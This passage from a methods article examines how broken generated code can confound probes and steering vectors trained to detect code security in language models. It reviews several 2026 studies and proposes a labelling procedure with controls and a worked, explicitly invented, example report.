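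Comparing secure and insecure working programs for the same task rules out both explanations. Wiryadi similarly ranked each vulnerable function against its own fixed version. The two functions have the same purpose and nearly the same text, so neither difficulty nor length shows which one is vulnerable.

The comparison requires tasks for which the model has written both secure and insecure working code, and activations that differ between those programs. A probe on the last token of an unchanged prompt gets the same activations for every program written for that task, so it can only predict which tasks tend to lead to insecure code. Sternfeld and colleagues partly avoid this limit by making small changes to each prompt, which gives them different activations for nearly the same task.

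## What published security probes and steering vectors were trained on

Whether broken outputs inflate a published result depends on which class they fell into. Three 2026 studies that trained probes or steering vectors for code security differ in which class that was. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes, to push the code towards a property such as security. They usually calculate it as the difference between the mean activations of two classes, so it picks up unintended differences between them, as a mean-difference probe does.

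| Study | Source of the code | Where broken code went |
|---|---|---|
| Sternfeld and colleagues | The model's answers to slightly altered prompts | The negative class |
| *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* | Several answers by the model to the same prompt | Probably the safe class, unless CodeQL found a flaw |
| *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* | Existing pairs of secure and insecure snippets | Largely absent |

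### Forecasts from altered prompts

Sternfeld and colleagues altered each token of every CWEval prompt in 18 ways. Six changed one character, six changed three characters, and six replaced the token with a similar one. Prompts average 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so each task has roughly 1,800 to 2,600 altered versions. The models generated code at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely next token, so differences between the programs come almost entirely from the altered prompts.

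Tiny changes sometimes had large effects. In a task about unpacking an archive, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out its check for path traversal.

The researchers trained two probes for each combination of model, language and weakness where at least 10% of the alterations changed the label. One probe predicted whether the code would work, and the other predicted whether it would be both working and secure. The mean AUC was about 0.70 for each model, with no systematic gap between the two targets.

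A program that fails the functional test is negative under both labels. The published pass rates for the unaltered prompts show how much of the joint label's negative class is simply broken. The share is the percentage of outputs that do not work, divided by the percentage that are not both working and secure:

| Model | C | C++ | Go | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | 94% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 40% |
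| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64% | 59% | 75% | 57% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 57% | 60% | 60% | 69% | 27% |

Broken programs make up most of the negatives in every language except Python. But these shares pool all the tasks in a language, while each probe was trained only on altered prompts for a single weakness. The mix may therefore vary by weakness, from nearly all broken programs to nearly all working but insecure ones. The researchers note that altering the prompt affected function at more places than it affected security, because a change in security alone requires the program to keep working.

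The published averages therefore fit two possible explanations of the equal AUCs. If 95% of a typical probe's negatives are broken, and the probe ranks acceptable code above broken code 70% of the time, its AUC will be 0.69 even if it has no information about security. If only 60% are broken and the ranking rate is the same, an AUC of 0.70 means that the probe also separates secure from insecure working code with an AUC of 0.70.

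### Input handling and secure defaults

The study's main finding is that the joint probes did better on *input-handling* weaknesses than on *secure-defaults* weaknesses, with a mean AUC of 0.753 against 0.674 (p = 0.009). The researchers sorted the weaknesses into these two groups by hand. Fixing an input-handling weakness, such as SQL injection, means adding a check or a transformation between outside input and a sensitive operation. Fixing a secure-defaults weakness, such as a weak key, usually means changing one value or function name.

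Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model has to plan an extra check before it starts writing, but can choose a key length when it reaches that token. Two exceptions seem to support this. The secure version of the AES encryption task needs several new statements and has the highest AUC among the secure defaults. The XPath injection fix, which changes only a query and its arguments, has the lowest AUC in the input-handling group.

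However, the functional probes show the same pattern, and a key that is too short rarely stops a program from working. Some weaknesses met the 10% threshold for only one target, so the table also compares the 15 that appear in both published lists.

| Group | Functional target | Joint target |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling, all published | 0.731 | 0.753 |
| Secure defaults, all published | 0.675 | 0.674 |
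| Input handling, the 7 in both lists | 0.710 | 0.739 |
| Secure defaults, the 8 in both lists | 0.675 | 0.685 |

Across those 15 weaknesses, the correlation between the functional and joint AUCs is 0.80. The exceptions also recur, with AES having the highest AUC among the secure defaults and XPath injection near the bottom of its group. A simpler explanation for most of the pattern is that outcomes of any kind are easier to predict on some tasks than on others.

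There may still be a security signal beyond the functional one. On the shared weaknesses, the gap between the groups is 5.4 points for the joint target and 3.5 for the functional target. That two-point difference is small compared with the margins of error, which are 3 to 4 points for each published mean. The best candidate for a security signal is command injection, where the joint AUC is 0.830 and the functional AUC is 0.713, but the two averages may cover different models and languages.

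The 10% threshold also removes some weaknesses from the security results. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker gets a script into a web page, has the highest functional AUC, 0.872, but no joint AUC. Log injection and HTTP response splitting have no joint AUC either. Models leave those two flaws in almost all their working code, so the joint label probably varied too little to train a probe.

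A probe trained only on working outputs would help separate the two explanations for the equal AUCs. Training it requires no new programs, because CWEval already gives separate functional and security verdicts. All alterations of the same token should also be on one side of the split between training and test data. The published split balances the labels, but the paper doesn't describe grouping by token. At some positions, more than 70% of the alterations changed the joint label, so a probe could score well by recognising which token had changed.

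### Pairs labelled by CodeQL

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* trained its probes and steering vectors on 4,260 pairs of Python programs, each with one safe and one vulnerable answer to the same ordinary prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten programs per prompt, and CodeQL labelled each one safe or vulnerable. In another 5,082 pairs, the vulnerable program came from a prompt that asked for a flaw. The researchers used these pairs only to test which parts of the model influence security. The full set of 9,342 pairs covers five weaknesses.

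Pairing answers to the same prompt is a strength because task difficulty cannot explain the difference between the two sides. The probes at the best layer reached 71–87% accuracy, depending on the weakness. These figures are probably a little high because the researchers kept the version of each probe that did best on the validation data.

The paper doesn't describe a filter or a third label for code that does not parse. CodeQL has no findings for a Python file it can't parse, so such a program would most likely have counted as safe. There are probably few of these, since syntax errors are rare in Python. Functionally wrong code is the larger concern, because CodeQL can label it and the pairs used for the safety vector were not filtered for correctness.

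The evaluation suggests how much wrong code the safe class can contain. The same model answered tasks from SeCodePLT, and GPT-4.1, told to ignore security, judged whether each program was correct. On 51 tasks about certificate validation (CWE-295), CodeQL passed 48 programs, but GPT-4.1 judged only 21 of the 51 correct. So GPT-4.1 judged at least 27 of the 48 "safe" programs wrong.

Of the 25 code-injection programs that CodeQL passed, at least 12 were wrong according to GPT-4.1, but at least 3 according to the benchmark's unit tests. Of all the code-injection programs, 43% passed the unit tests, while GPT-4.1 accepted 25%. GPT-4.1's list of errors has no entry for syntax errors and treats a missing dependency declaration as negligible. On a sample of 500 programs, though, GPT-4.1 agreed with a human on 467.

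Functionally wrong code biases a safety vector only if one side of the pairs contains more of it than the other, and the paper does not give the share of wrong code on either side. The researchers write that too few programs were both safe and correct to calculate a stable correctness vector. But they fine-tuned a comparison model on 1,000 such programs per weakness, so the shortage may have applied only to part of the data.

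The two programs in a pair also tend to differ in more than security. GPT-4.1 classified only 6–9% of the pairs for each weakness as minimal edits, such as deleting the argument `verify=False`, and 22–50% as substantial rewrites. In one pair, the vulnerable program adds a product review to a text file, while the safe one accepts it through a validated form and stores it in a database. For path traversal, GPT-4.1 could not identify a dominant type of fix in 64% of the pairs.

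### A second direction for correctness

Steering with the safety vector alone often lowered the share of correct programs. The researchers applied the vector to selected *attention heads*, the units in each layer that carry information between tokens. For path traversal, the vulnerability rate fell from 32.9% to 27.1%, but the share of correct programs fell from 72.9% to 54.3%. Correctness also fell for three of the other four weaknesses. The researchers attribute this to side effects on nearby parts of the model that govern correctness. The labels are another possible cause, because the vector would point partly towards wrong code if the safe side of the pairs contained more of it than the other side.

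Their remedy, DuoSteer, adds a second vector for correctness. They calculated it from about 400 pairs per weakness, each with one safe, correct program and one safe but incorrect one. CodeQL had passed both programs in each pair, so a detectable vulnerability could not explain the difference. To get enough pairs, they added programs that the model had written while they steered it towards safety.

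The correctness vector uses pairs of safe programs, which keeps vulnerabilities out of it. The safety vector has no equivalent control. Using pairs of correct programs, one safe and one vulnerable, would keep incorrect code out of the safety vector.

The researchers also tried a single vector pointing from vulnerable and incorrect programs towards safe and correct ones. It did worse than DuoSteer on all five weaknesses. At steering strengths above 3, the model wrote empty strings, repeated tokens or text that was not code, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't reliably score security or correctness.

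The angle between the two vectors is an indirect check on the labels. Averaged over all 1,024 heads, their cosine similarity is between −0.16 and +0.08 for every weakness, so they are close to perpendicular. At the 32 heads that most influence safety, it ranges from −0.20 for path traversal to +0.15 for code injection.

Suppose that security and correctness really are at right angles and equally strong in the activations, but the safe side of the pairs contains 20 percentage points more incorrect programs than the vulnerable side. The safety vector then includes a fifth of the correctness vector with a minus sign:

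```
measured safety vector = security − 0.2 × correctness
cosine with correctness = −0.2 / √(1 + 0.2²) ≈ −0.20
```

This matches the figure for path traversal, although many other things could produce the same angle. For code injection and certificate validation, the cosine is positive, so by the same reasoning more of the incorrect programs would be on the vulnerable side. On these assumptions, incorrect programs may have changed the direction of some of the safety vectors, but they were not the main influence on them.

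High probe accuracy also does not show that the model uses the information. When the researchers switched off heads one at a time, a head's rank by probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its effect on the model's preference for safe code (the correlation was at most 0.072 in either direction).

### A product in place of the joint rate

The study scores each method as C(1 − V), where C is the share of correct programs and V is the share that CodeQL flags. This score equals the joint rate, the share of programs that are both correct and unflagged, only if CodeQL flags correct programs as often as incorrect ones.

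On the 51 tasks about unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), where a program loads data that can contain commands, the unsteered model wrote 30 correct programs, and CodeQL passed 18. The score is 58.8% × 35.3%, or 20.8%. But all 18 safe programs could be among the 30 correct ones, or none could, because 21 programs were incorrect. The true joint rate could be anything from 0 to 35.3%. In general:

```
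lowest possible joint rate:   C − V, or 0 if that is negative
highest possible joint rate:  the smaller of C and 1 − V
```

The table applies these limits to the published results for Llama:

| Weakness | Score, unsteered | Possible joint rate | Score, DuoSteer | Possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9% | 40.0–67.1% | 43.0% | 31.4–61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 40.7% | 35.3–45.1% | 79.1% | 78.4–82.4% |
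| Code injection | 12.5% | 0–25.5% | 17.2% | 0–27.5% |
| Certificate validation | 38.8% | 35.3–41.2% | 56.0% | 52.9–60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 20.8% | 0–35.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

DuoSteer's two largest gains in the joint rate were at least 33 points for cross-site scripting and at least 59 for unsafe deserialisation, whether or not independence is assumed. For certificate validation, the minimum gain is 12 points, though with 51 tasks, chance could account for some of it. For path traversal and code injection, the published totals do not show whether the joint rate rose or fell.

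It is hard to assume that security and correctness are independent when a method breaks a lot of code. The researchers also tested prompts that list pitfalls to avoid. On the deserialisation tasks, these prompts cut the vulnerability rate from 64.7% to 11.8%, but only 8 of the 51 programs were correct. CodeQL passed 45 programs, so at least 37 of the programs it passed were wrong. The researchers have security and correctness results for every program, so they could calculate the actual share that is both secure and correct without a new experiment.

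### A vector from choosing between snippets

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* computes its vectors from dataset snippets rather than code the model wrote, so it avoids broken outputs. The researchers took 50 pairs from CyberNative, a synthetic collection of vulnerable snippets with corrected versions, and checked that the code was valid. Each prompt shows both snippets, labelled (A) and (B), and asks the model to choose one. The researchers appended each answer in turn and recorded the activations. The security vector is the average difference in activations between choosing the secure snippet and choosing the insecure one. They varied the order of the snippets so that the effect of the letter would cancel out.

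They made a correctness vector in a similar way, from working functions and copies with subtle bugs they had inserted. This vector is almost unrelated to the security vector in general-purpose models but overlaps with it more in code-specialised models, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.44. The data contained no failed generations, so they cannot explain the overlap.

Models trained mainly on code may connect the two properties more closely. Alternatively, both vectors may partly represent choosing the better of two snippets, whatever makes it better. Pairs that differ only in another quality, such as readability, could help distinguish these explanations.

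The vector can also depend on which collection the pairs come from. The researchers found that 50 pairs from CyberNative gave almost the same vector as the whole collection. But when they calculated Llama 3.1's vector from SafeCoder's training pairs instead, the new vector's cosine similarity with the original was only 0.58 at the middle layer they examined. For StarCoder2, it was 0.95.

Broken code becomes an issue again when researchers measure the effect of steering. For Llama 3.1, tripling the steering strength raised the SVEN security rate, which ignores whether the code works, from 66.5% to 67.4%, but the joint rate of secure and working code fell from 52.9% to 48.4%.

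### Probes on repaired code

Several other studies trained on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. These pairs contain few broken programs, but the model reads code it did not write. Wiryadi used pairs from the SVEN collection and measured AUCs of 0.77–0.85 on Python functions from projects that were not in the training data. Splitting by project kept near-copies of the same code from appearing in both the training and test sets.

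C code gave weaker results. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three collections of paired C programs. It found a direction along which the vulnerable version lay further than its fix in 87–88% of pairs. But when a probe labeled programs one at a time, its AUC peaked at 0.648. The difference between a program and its fix is small compared with the differences between unrelated programs, so the two classes overlap.

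A probe can correctly rank two answers to the same task by security and still fail to separate secure from insecure programs across many tasks. This matters to anyone who labels generated programs individually. Broken code may be much easier to detect across tasks than insecure code, so a probe could rely on whether code is broken if that correlates with the security labels.

Large edits can also dominate an average over repaired pairs. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) builds steering vectors from 12,000 examples of misused cryptographic functions. One variant scales every repair's activation difference to the same length before averaging, so a long rewrite counts no more than a one-word fix.

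Steering vectors and probes from repaired code can also work on code that a model is writing. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* describes linear probes that reached 69–82% accuracy on SVEN pairs for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. During generation, the method adds a correction for a weakness only when its probe detects a risk. For the 7B model, one type of correction raised the security rate from 76.8% to 84.3%, compared with 81.7% when the corrections were applied all the time without the probes.

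That security rate may, however, count broken code as insecure. One faulty variant of the method made the model write unreasonable outputs, and its security rate was only 6.3%. If programs without findings had counted as secure, these outputs should have scored close to 100%, so the scoring probably counted unusable outputs as insecure. If so, some of the reported security gain could come from the model writing fewer broken programs. The researchers tested function on HumanEval, a different set of tasks, so the size of this effect cannot be calculated from the published figures.

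## A labelling procedure that keeps the information

The published studies often leave it unclear how much of a result comes from broken code, even though the researchers had results for each program. The procedure below keeps these per-program results and adds the checks a probe needs. Some steps follow published examples and others rest on reasoning alone, as noted at each step.

### Step 1: Store results in separate fields

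Each output gets one record, which contains no final label. The last column shows the entries for the version of `find_user` with the missing bracket.

| Field | Possible values | Missing-bracket version |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Code, comments only, refusal, empty | Code |
| Complete | Yes, or stopped at the token limit | Yes |
| Parsed | Yes, no | No |
| Built or loaded | Yes, no | No |
| Functional tests | Pass, fail, undecided, and the share passed | Fail, 0% |
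| Security test | Pass, fail, undecided | Undecided |
| Each analyzer | Finding, no finding, undecided | Bandit: undecided |
| Verdict from the text | Secure, insecure, undecided, not judged | Insecure |
| Harness fault | None, or a description | None |

"Undecided" means the tool could not reach a verdict. Assigning this value requires a script that reads extraction logs and lists of skipped files, and a security test that confirms the program loaded before the attack. Writing the script takes the most effort in this step.

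*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to pick the secure program from several candidates, follows part of this practice. It excludes programs that its test environment could not measure, rather than counting them as failures. Six samples from each of 12 models on 899 tasks would make 64,728 programs, and the study reports 63,684, so all exclusions removed about 1.6%.

In *SoK*, a survey with new experiments, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) do not label a web application secure just because no exploit succeeded, since many exploits could not run. If they did, most of Qwen2.5-14B's "secure" applications would have been broken, because the model passed the functional tests on only 12.8% of their *BaxBench* tasks.

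Separate fields also make mistakes easier to find. Readers can see the problem with Tessa and colleagues' consensus rate only because they also published the rate for each tool.

A short function can then derive the label under any rule:

```python
def label(r, rule):
    if r["harness_fault"] or r["functional"] == "undecided":
        return "unresolved"
    if r["functional"] == "pass":
        return {"pass": "secure", "fail": "insecure",
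                "undecided": "unresolved"}[r["security_test"]]
    # From here on, the output is broken.
    if rule == "as written":
        return r["text_verdict"]
    return {"count as secure": "secure",
            "count as insecure": "insecure",
            "exclude": "excluded",
            "separate class": "broken"}[rule]
```

The function labels working code by its security test result. A study without security tests would use the field for an analyzer's result instead, with the same three outcomes.

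### Step 2: Repair the harness and rerun everything

Researchers should first run the benchmark's own reference solutions, since any failure there is the harness's fault. After repairing the harness, they should rerun all the programs, not only the failed ones. If a test fails at random 5% of the time, rerunning only the failures turns some of them into passes but leaves every lucky pass in place. This advice rests on reasoning, but Sternfeld and colleagues ran a related check. They generated three completions for each unaltered prompt at temperature 0, and the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases.

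Code extraction needs the same care. Rahman and colleagues score each code block in a reply by how likely it is to be a complete program and keep the highest-scoring one. They merge that block with others only if it does not parse on its own.

An output counts as cut off only if it is still unfinished after the researcher raises the token limit, as Santos de Moura and colleagues did for reasoning models. Continuing from the stored text is better than starting again, because a new sample may be a different program. Some replies repeat themselves forever, so the researcher must also fix the higher limit in advance, for example at four times the length of the longest working reply. This takes extra computing time, most of it spent on replies that never finish.

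### Step 3: Fix the labelling rule before seeing probe results

A researcher with four labelling rules, three token positions and 30 layers can train 360 probes. The best of them will score well partly by chance, and if the researcher chooses the labelling rule after seeing the scores, it may be the one that makes broken code easiest for the probe to detect.

Bulut (2026) took strict steps to avoid this in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of whether activations predict success in mathematics. Bulut recorded every decision rule in a dated amendment before seeing the outcomes it governed, used the test problems once, and marked later analyses as such. Rahman and colleagues chose their settings using 70% of the tasks. On the other 30%, their method beat a random choice by 19.9 percentage points, close to the 21.6 points overall.

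By contrast, the main results in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* use steering settings chosen on the evaluation tasks. The paper also reports results with settings chosen on separate data, where the steered model still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses.

The plan should allow for an unclear result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's activations help predict if its answer is correct, beyond what the question alone predicts. Its advance plan classed one result as "unresolved", but the plan's headline rule had only two labels, so the same result was labelled "mostly difficulty".

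A rule fixed early may not cover every failure, because models fail in ways nobody expected. A pilot on a few tasks will reveal many of these. Researchers can still amend the rule after the pilot, provided they have not seen probe scores for the outputs concerned.

### Step 4: Compare working programs for the same prompt

The main probe should distinguish secure working programs from insecure working ones, and its main score should compare only programs written for the same prompt. Broken code and task difficulty then cannot explain the result, as long as the probe uses activations from the reply rather than from the shared prompt.

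Bulut gives a formula for how much an ordinary AUC depends on such comparisons. If λ is the share of all positive–negative pairs in which both programs answer the same prompt, then:

```
pooled AUC = λ × within-prompt AUC + (1 − λ) × between-prompt AUC
```

With one sample per prompt, λ is zero, and even with ten it can be tiny. Suppose model A's 1,000 programs include ten for each of 100 prompts, and 24 of the prompts have both secure and insecure working programs. Those prompts might supply 312 same-prompt pairs, out of 420 × 280 = 117,600 pairs overall. λ is then 0.27%, so the pooled AUC would be almost the same whether the probe ranked same-prompt programs perfectly or at random.

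In Bulut's data, a probe that read a reasoning model's activations after four tokens had a pooled AUC of 0.849 on mathematics problems, but only 0.496 when it compared attempts at the same problem.

Enough pairs are hard to find. In Rahman and colleagues' data, for 86% of insecure working programs, all the other working samples from the same model, task and temperature were also insecure. Across their 11 open models, 1,305 combinations of task and model, about 13% of the total, had both secure and insecure working programs. Bulut had 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, but outcomes varied enough for only 22 problems.

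More samples help if the model occasionally produces the rarer outcome. If 5% of the working programs for a prompt are secure, the chance of getting at least one secure program is 40% with ten working samples and 92% with fifty. A higher temperature or slightly altered prompts can also add variety. Pairs made by asking the model for vulnerable code should not be used to train the probe, because it could learn to detect the request.

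If few pairs remain, the result covers only tasks for which the model sometimes writes secure code and sometimes insecure code. It omits flaws that the model writes every time, such as log injection, and these flaws may matter most to users. A researcher can still report a probe trained across prompts, but should describe it as predicting which tasks lead to insecure code.

Programs written for the same prompt should always be on the same side of the split between training and test data, just as Wiryadi kept each project on one side.

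### Step 5: Have people judge a sample of broken code

Two judges read the same random sample of the broken outputs and mark each one secure, insecure or undecided, following written criteria. They should work independently and without seeing the probe's scores, because a judge who knows that the probe scored a program as insecure may look harder for a flaw. At three minutes per program, two judges need ten hours in total for 100 programs.

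Raw agreement is a poor measure if most of the sample is undecided. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose each judge marks 80 of 100 programs undecided, 14 insecure and 6 secure. They would agree on about 66 by chance. If they actually agree on 92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.76.

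*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* offers a partial precedent. The agreement between GPT-4.1 and one of the paper's authors, mentioned earlier, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87. But they were judging correctness, not security, and the paper does not describe blind judging. The case for blind security judgements on broken code therefore rests on reasoning rather than on the paper's results.

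Patir and colleagues asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to criticise and improve its own code. On one encryption task, it replaced AES-CBC with AES-GCM, which also detects tampering. The program then failed the functional test because the benchmark's decryption step expected CBC. A judge could still record that the model had made a security-conscious choice.

### Step 6: Keep the original text with its activations

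A language model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it. If a script adds the missing bracket at the end of `find_user`, the activations at the earlier line with the SQL query stay the same, so the researcher can use the repaired program's label for a probe on that line's activations. If the repair changes something before that line, the activations recorded after the change were computed from text that differs from the repaired program.

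One remedy is to run the repaired program through the model and record new activations. This changes the question, however, because the probe then shows what the model represents while reading code it did not write in that form.

Repair by the model itself changes even more. In Di Cicco's experiment, each repair started from a new prompt that contained the task, the failed code and the error message. Of the 266 tasks that initially failed, only 20 succeeded within the next four attempts, 14 of them at the first repair. Di Cicco had planned to look for a pattern in the activations that marks a successful repair, but 14 examples were too few to estimate one.

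Resampling until the code works keeps each text paired with its activations, but it changes which programs the study covers. It removes refusals, and each hard prompt supplies as many programs as each easy one. For model A, this lowers the security rate of working code from 60% to 52%, as in the earlier example of a company that asks again after every failure.

Both methods are acceptable if the researcher keeps every attempt, numbers it, and links each repaired program to its original. The reported rates should come from the first attempts only. These rules are based on reasoning and mainly require extra disk space.

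### Step 7: Run controls on the probe

The controls use the same records and need little or no new code from the model. For most of them, the only extra work is training a few more small classifiers.

| Control | Expected if the probe detects security | Expected if it detects whether code works | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a correctness probe on the same data | The two probes rank programs differently | They rank programs almost identically | Sternfeld and colleagues trained both kinds |
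| Test the security probe only on working code | AUC stays above 0.5 | AUC falls to about 0.5 | Reasoning |
| Score held-out broken code | Programs judged insecure from their text score as less secure than those judged secure | Broken programs score alike, whatever the judges found | Reasoning |
| Remove length and correctness | AUC falls slightly | AUC falls to about 0.5 | Precedents for length, reasoning for correctness |
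| Train under each labelling rule | AUC on working code stays well above 0.5 | AUC on working code stays near 0.5, and broken code moves from one end of the scale to the other | Reasoning |

The correctness probe needs the same layer, token position and training size as the security probe. Otherwise, a difference between them may come from the setup. Step 5 alone may not provide enough judged programs for the test on held-out broken code. A sample with 14 insecure and 6 secure programs gives only 84 insecure-secure pairs, so a researcher who relies on this control should judge several hundred broken outputs.

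*How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that activations contain information about how long a reply will be. On school mathematics problems, a probe estimated total reply length with an average error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple rule based on length did better than two probes in all 20 runs. That study also corrected a probe's scores for length, difficulty and the source of the problem, and repeated an analysis without the replies that its script could not parse.

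Comparing replies to the same prompt does not remove the effect of length either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and its probe largely detected when each answer committed to a result. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the incorrect answer committed first, but only 52% of the other pairs.

Correcting for length can remove part of the real security signal. Rahman and colleagues note that secure programs are typically longer because they add checks and error handling. Researchers should therefore report the AUC before and after the correction, along with the score of length alone. They should also fit the correction on training data only, as Di Cicco did.

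**Correctness.** A researcher can find a correctness direction by comparing working and functionally wrong programs that are all secure, as *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* did. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length 1, this formula removes it from the activations *h*:

```
h_new = h − (h · u) × u
```

If the security and correctness directions have a cosine similarity of 0.44, the highest value in the snippet experiments described earlier, the security direction keeps about 90% of its length after the correctness component is removed. A genuine security signal should therefore mostly survive. But the formula removes only one linear direction, and some correctness information can lie outside it. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a case where a small neural network predicted success with an AUC of 0.76, while a linear probe reached only 0.64. Training a new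 correctness probe on the altered activations will show how much correctness information is left.

**Labelling rules.** An example shows why the last control works. Suppose the activations have two equally strong, independent components, one for security and one for whether the code works. Secure working programs score 1 on both. Insecure working programs score 0 and 1, and broken programs average 0.6 and 0. A mean-difference probe trained on model A's programs then gives each component this weight:

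| Rule in training | Weight on security | Weight on working |
|---|---|---|
| Broken count as insecure | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Broken excluded | 1.00 | 0 |
| Broken count as secure | 0.83 | −0.42 |

Across the three probes, the weight on security stays positive, while the weight on whether the code works changes sign. All three can still separate secure from insecure working code, because the component for whether the code works is the same for every working program. If the activations contained no security information, the weight on security would be zero, and all three probes would perform at chance on working code.

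These controls rule out difficulty as an explanation only if the researcher also compares programs written for the same prompt. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the type of weakness alone predicted with an AUC of 0.77 whether a working program was insecure. That is a useful baseline for a probe trained across tasks to beat.

### Step 8: Report the counts with the rates

Patir and colleagues report the functional, joint and conditional rates, and one of their results shows why all three are needed. They gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini the 119 CWEval tasks, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to criticise and improve its own code. The counts and bounds below follow from their percentages.

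| Measure | Plain prompt | With self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 101 (84.9%) | 71 (59.7%) |
| Working and secure (joint rate) | 72 (60.5%) | 68 (57.1%) |
| Conditional secure rate | 71.3% | 95.8% |
| Bounds on the security rate | 60.5–75.6% | 57.1–97.5% |

The conditional rate rises by more than 24 points, even though the model produced four fewer programs that both worked and were secure. The published conditional rates must exclude tasks without a working program, because with one program per task, counting those tasks as zero would make the conditional rate equal the joint rate.

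A complete report for model A could look like this. The whole example is invented, including the probe results and the judges' findings.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| **Outputs** | |
| Prompts and samples | 100 prompts, 10 samples each |
| Unresolved harness faults | 0 |
| Did not parse | 100 |
| Ran but failed the functional tests | 200, of which an analyzer flagged 30 |
| Working and insecure | 280 |
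| Working and secure | 420 |
| Prompts without a working program | 4 |
| Prompts with both secure and insecure working programs | 24 |
| **Rates** | |
| Functional rate | 700 / 1,000 = 70% |
| Joint rate | 420 / 1,000 = 42% |
| Conditional secure rate, pooled | 420 / 700 = 60% |
| Bounds, all broken programs included | 42–72% |
| Bounds, only broken programs whose text decides the matter | 55–63%, based on an estimated 60 such programs |
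| **Judged sample of broken code** | |
| Verdicts on 100 programs | 14 insecure, 6 secure, 80 undecided |
| Agreement between judges | 92%, kappa 0.76 |
| **Probe on working code** | |
| Class balance | 60% secure, 40% insecure |
| Accuracy across prompts | 80%; always guessing "secure" gives 60%, and task difficulty alone gives 79% |
| AUC across prompts | 0.78; task difficulty alone gives 0.77 |
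| AUC within prompts (main result) | 0.64, from 312 pairs on 24 prompts |
| 95% interval for the main result | 0.53–0.75, from resampling whole prompts |

An accuracy of 80% is well above the 60% from always guessing the same label, but a rule that uses only whether a task is easy or hard does almost as well. The within-prompt AUC of 0.64 is the better evidence that the activations contain information about security. Its interval is wide because the 312 pairs come from only 24 prompts, and pairs from the same prompt are not independent.
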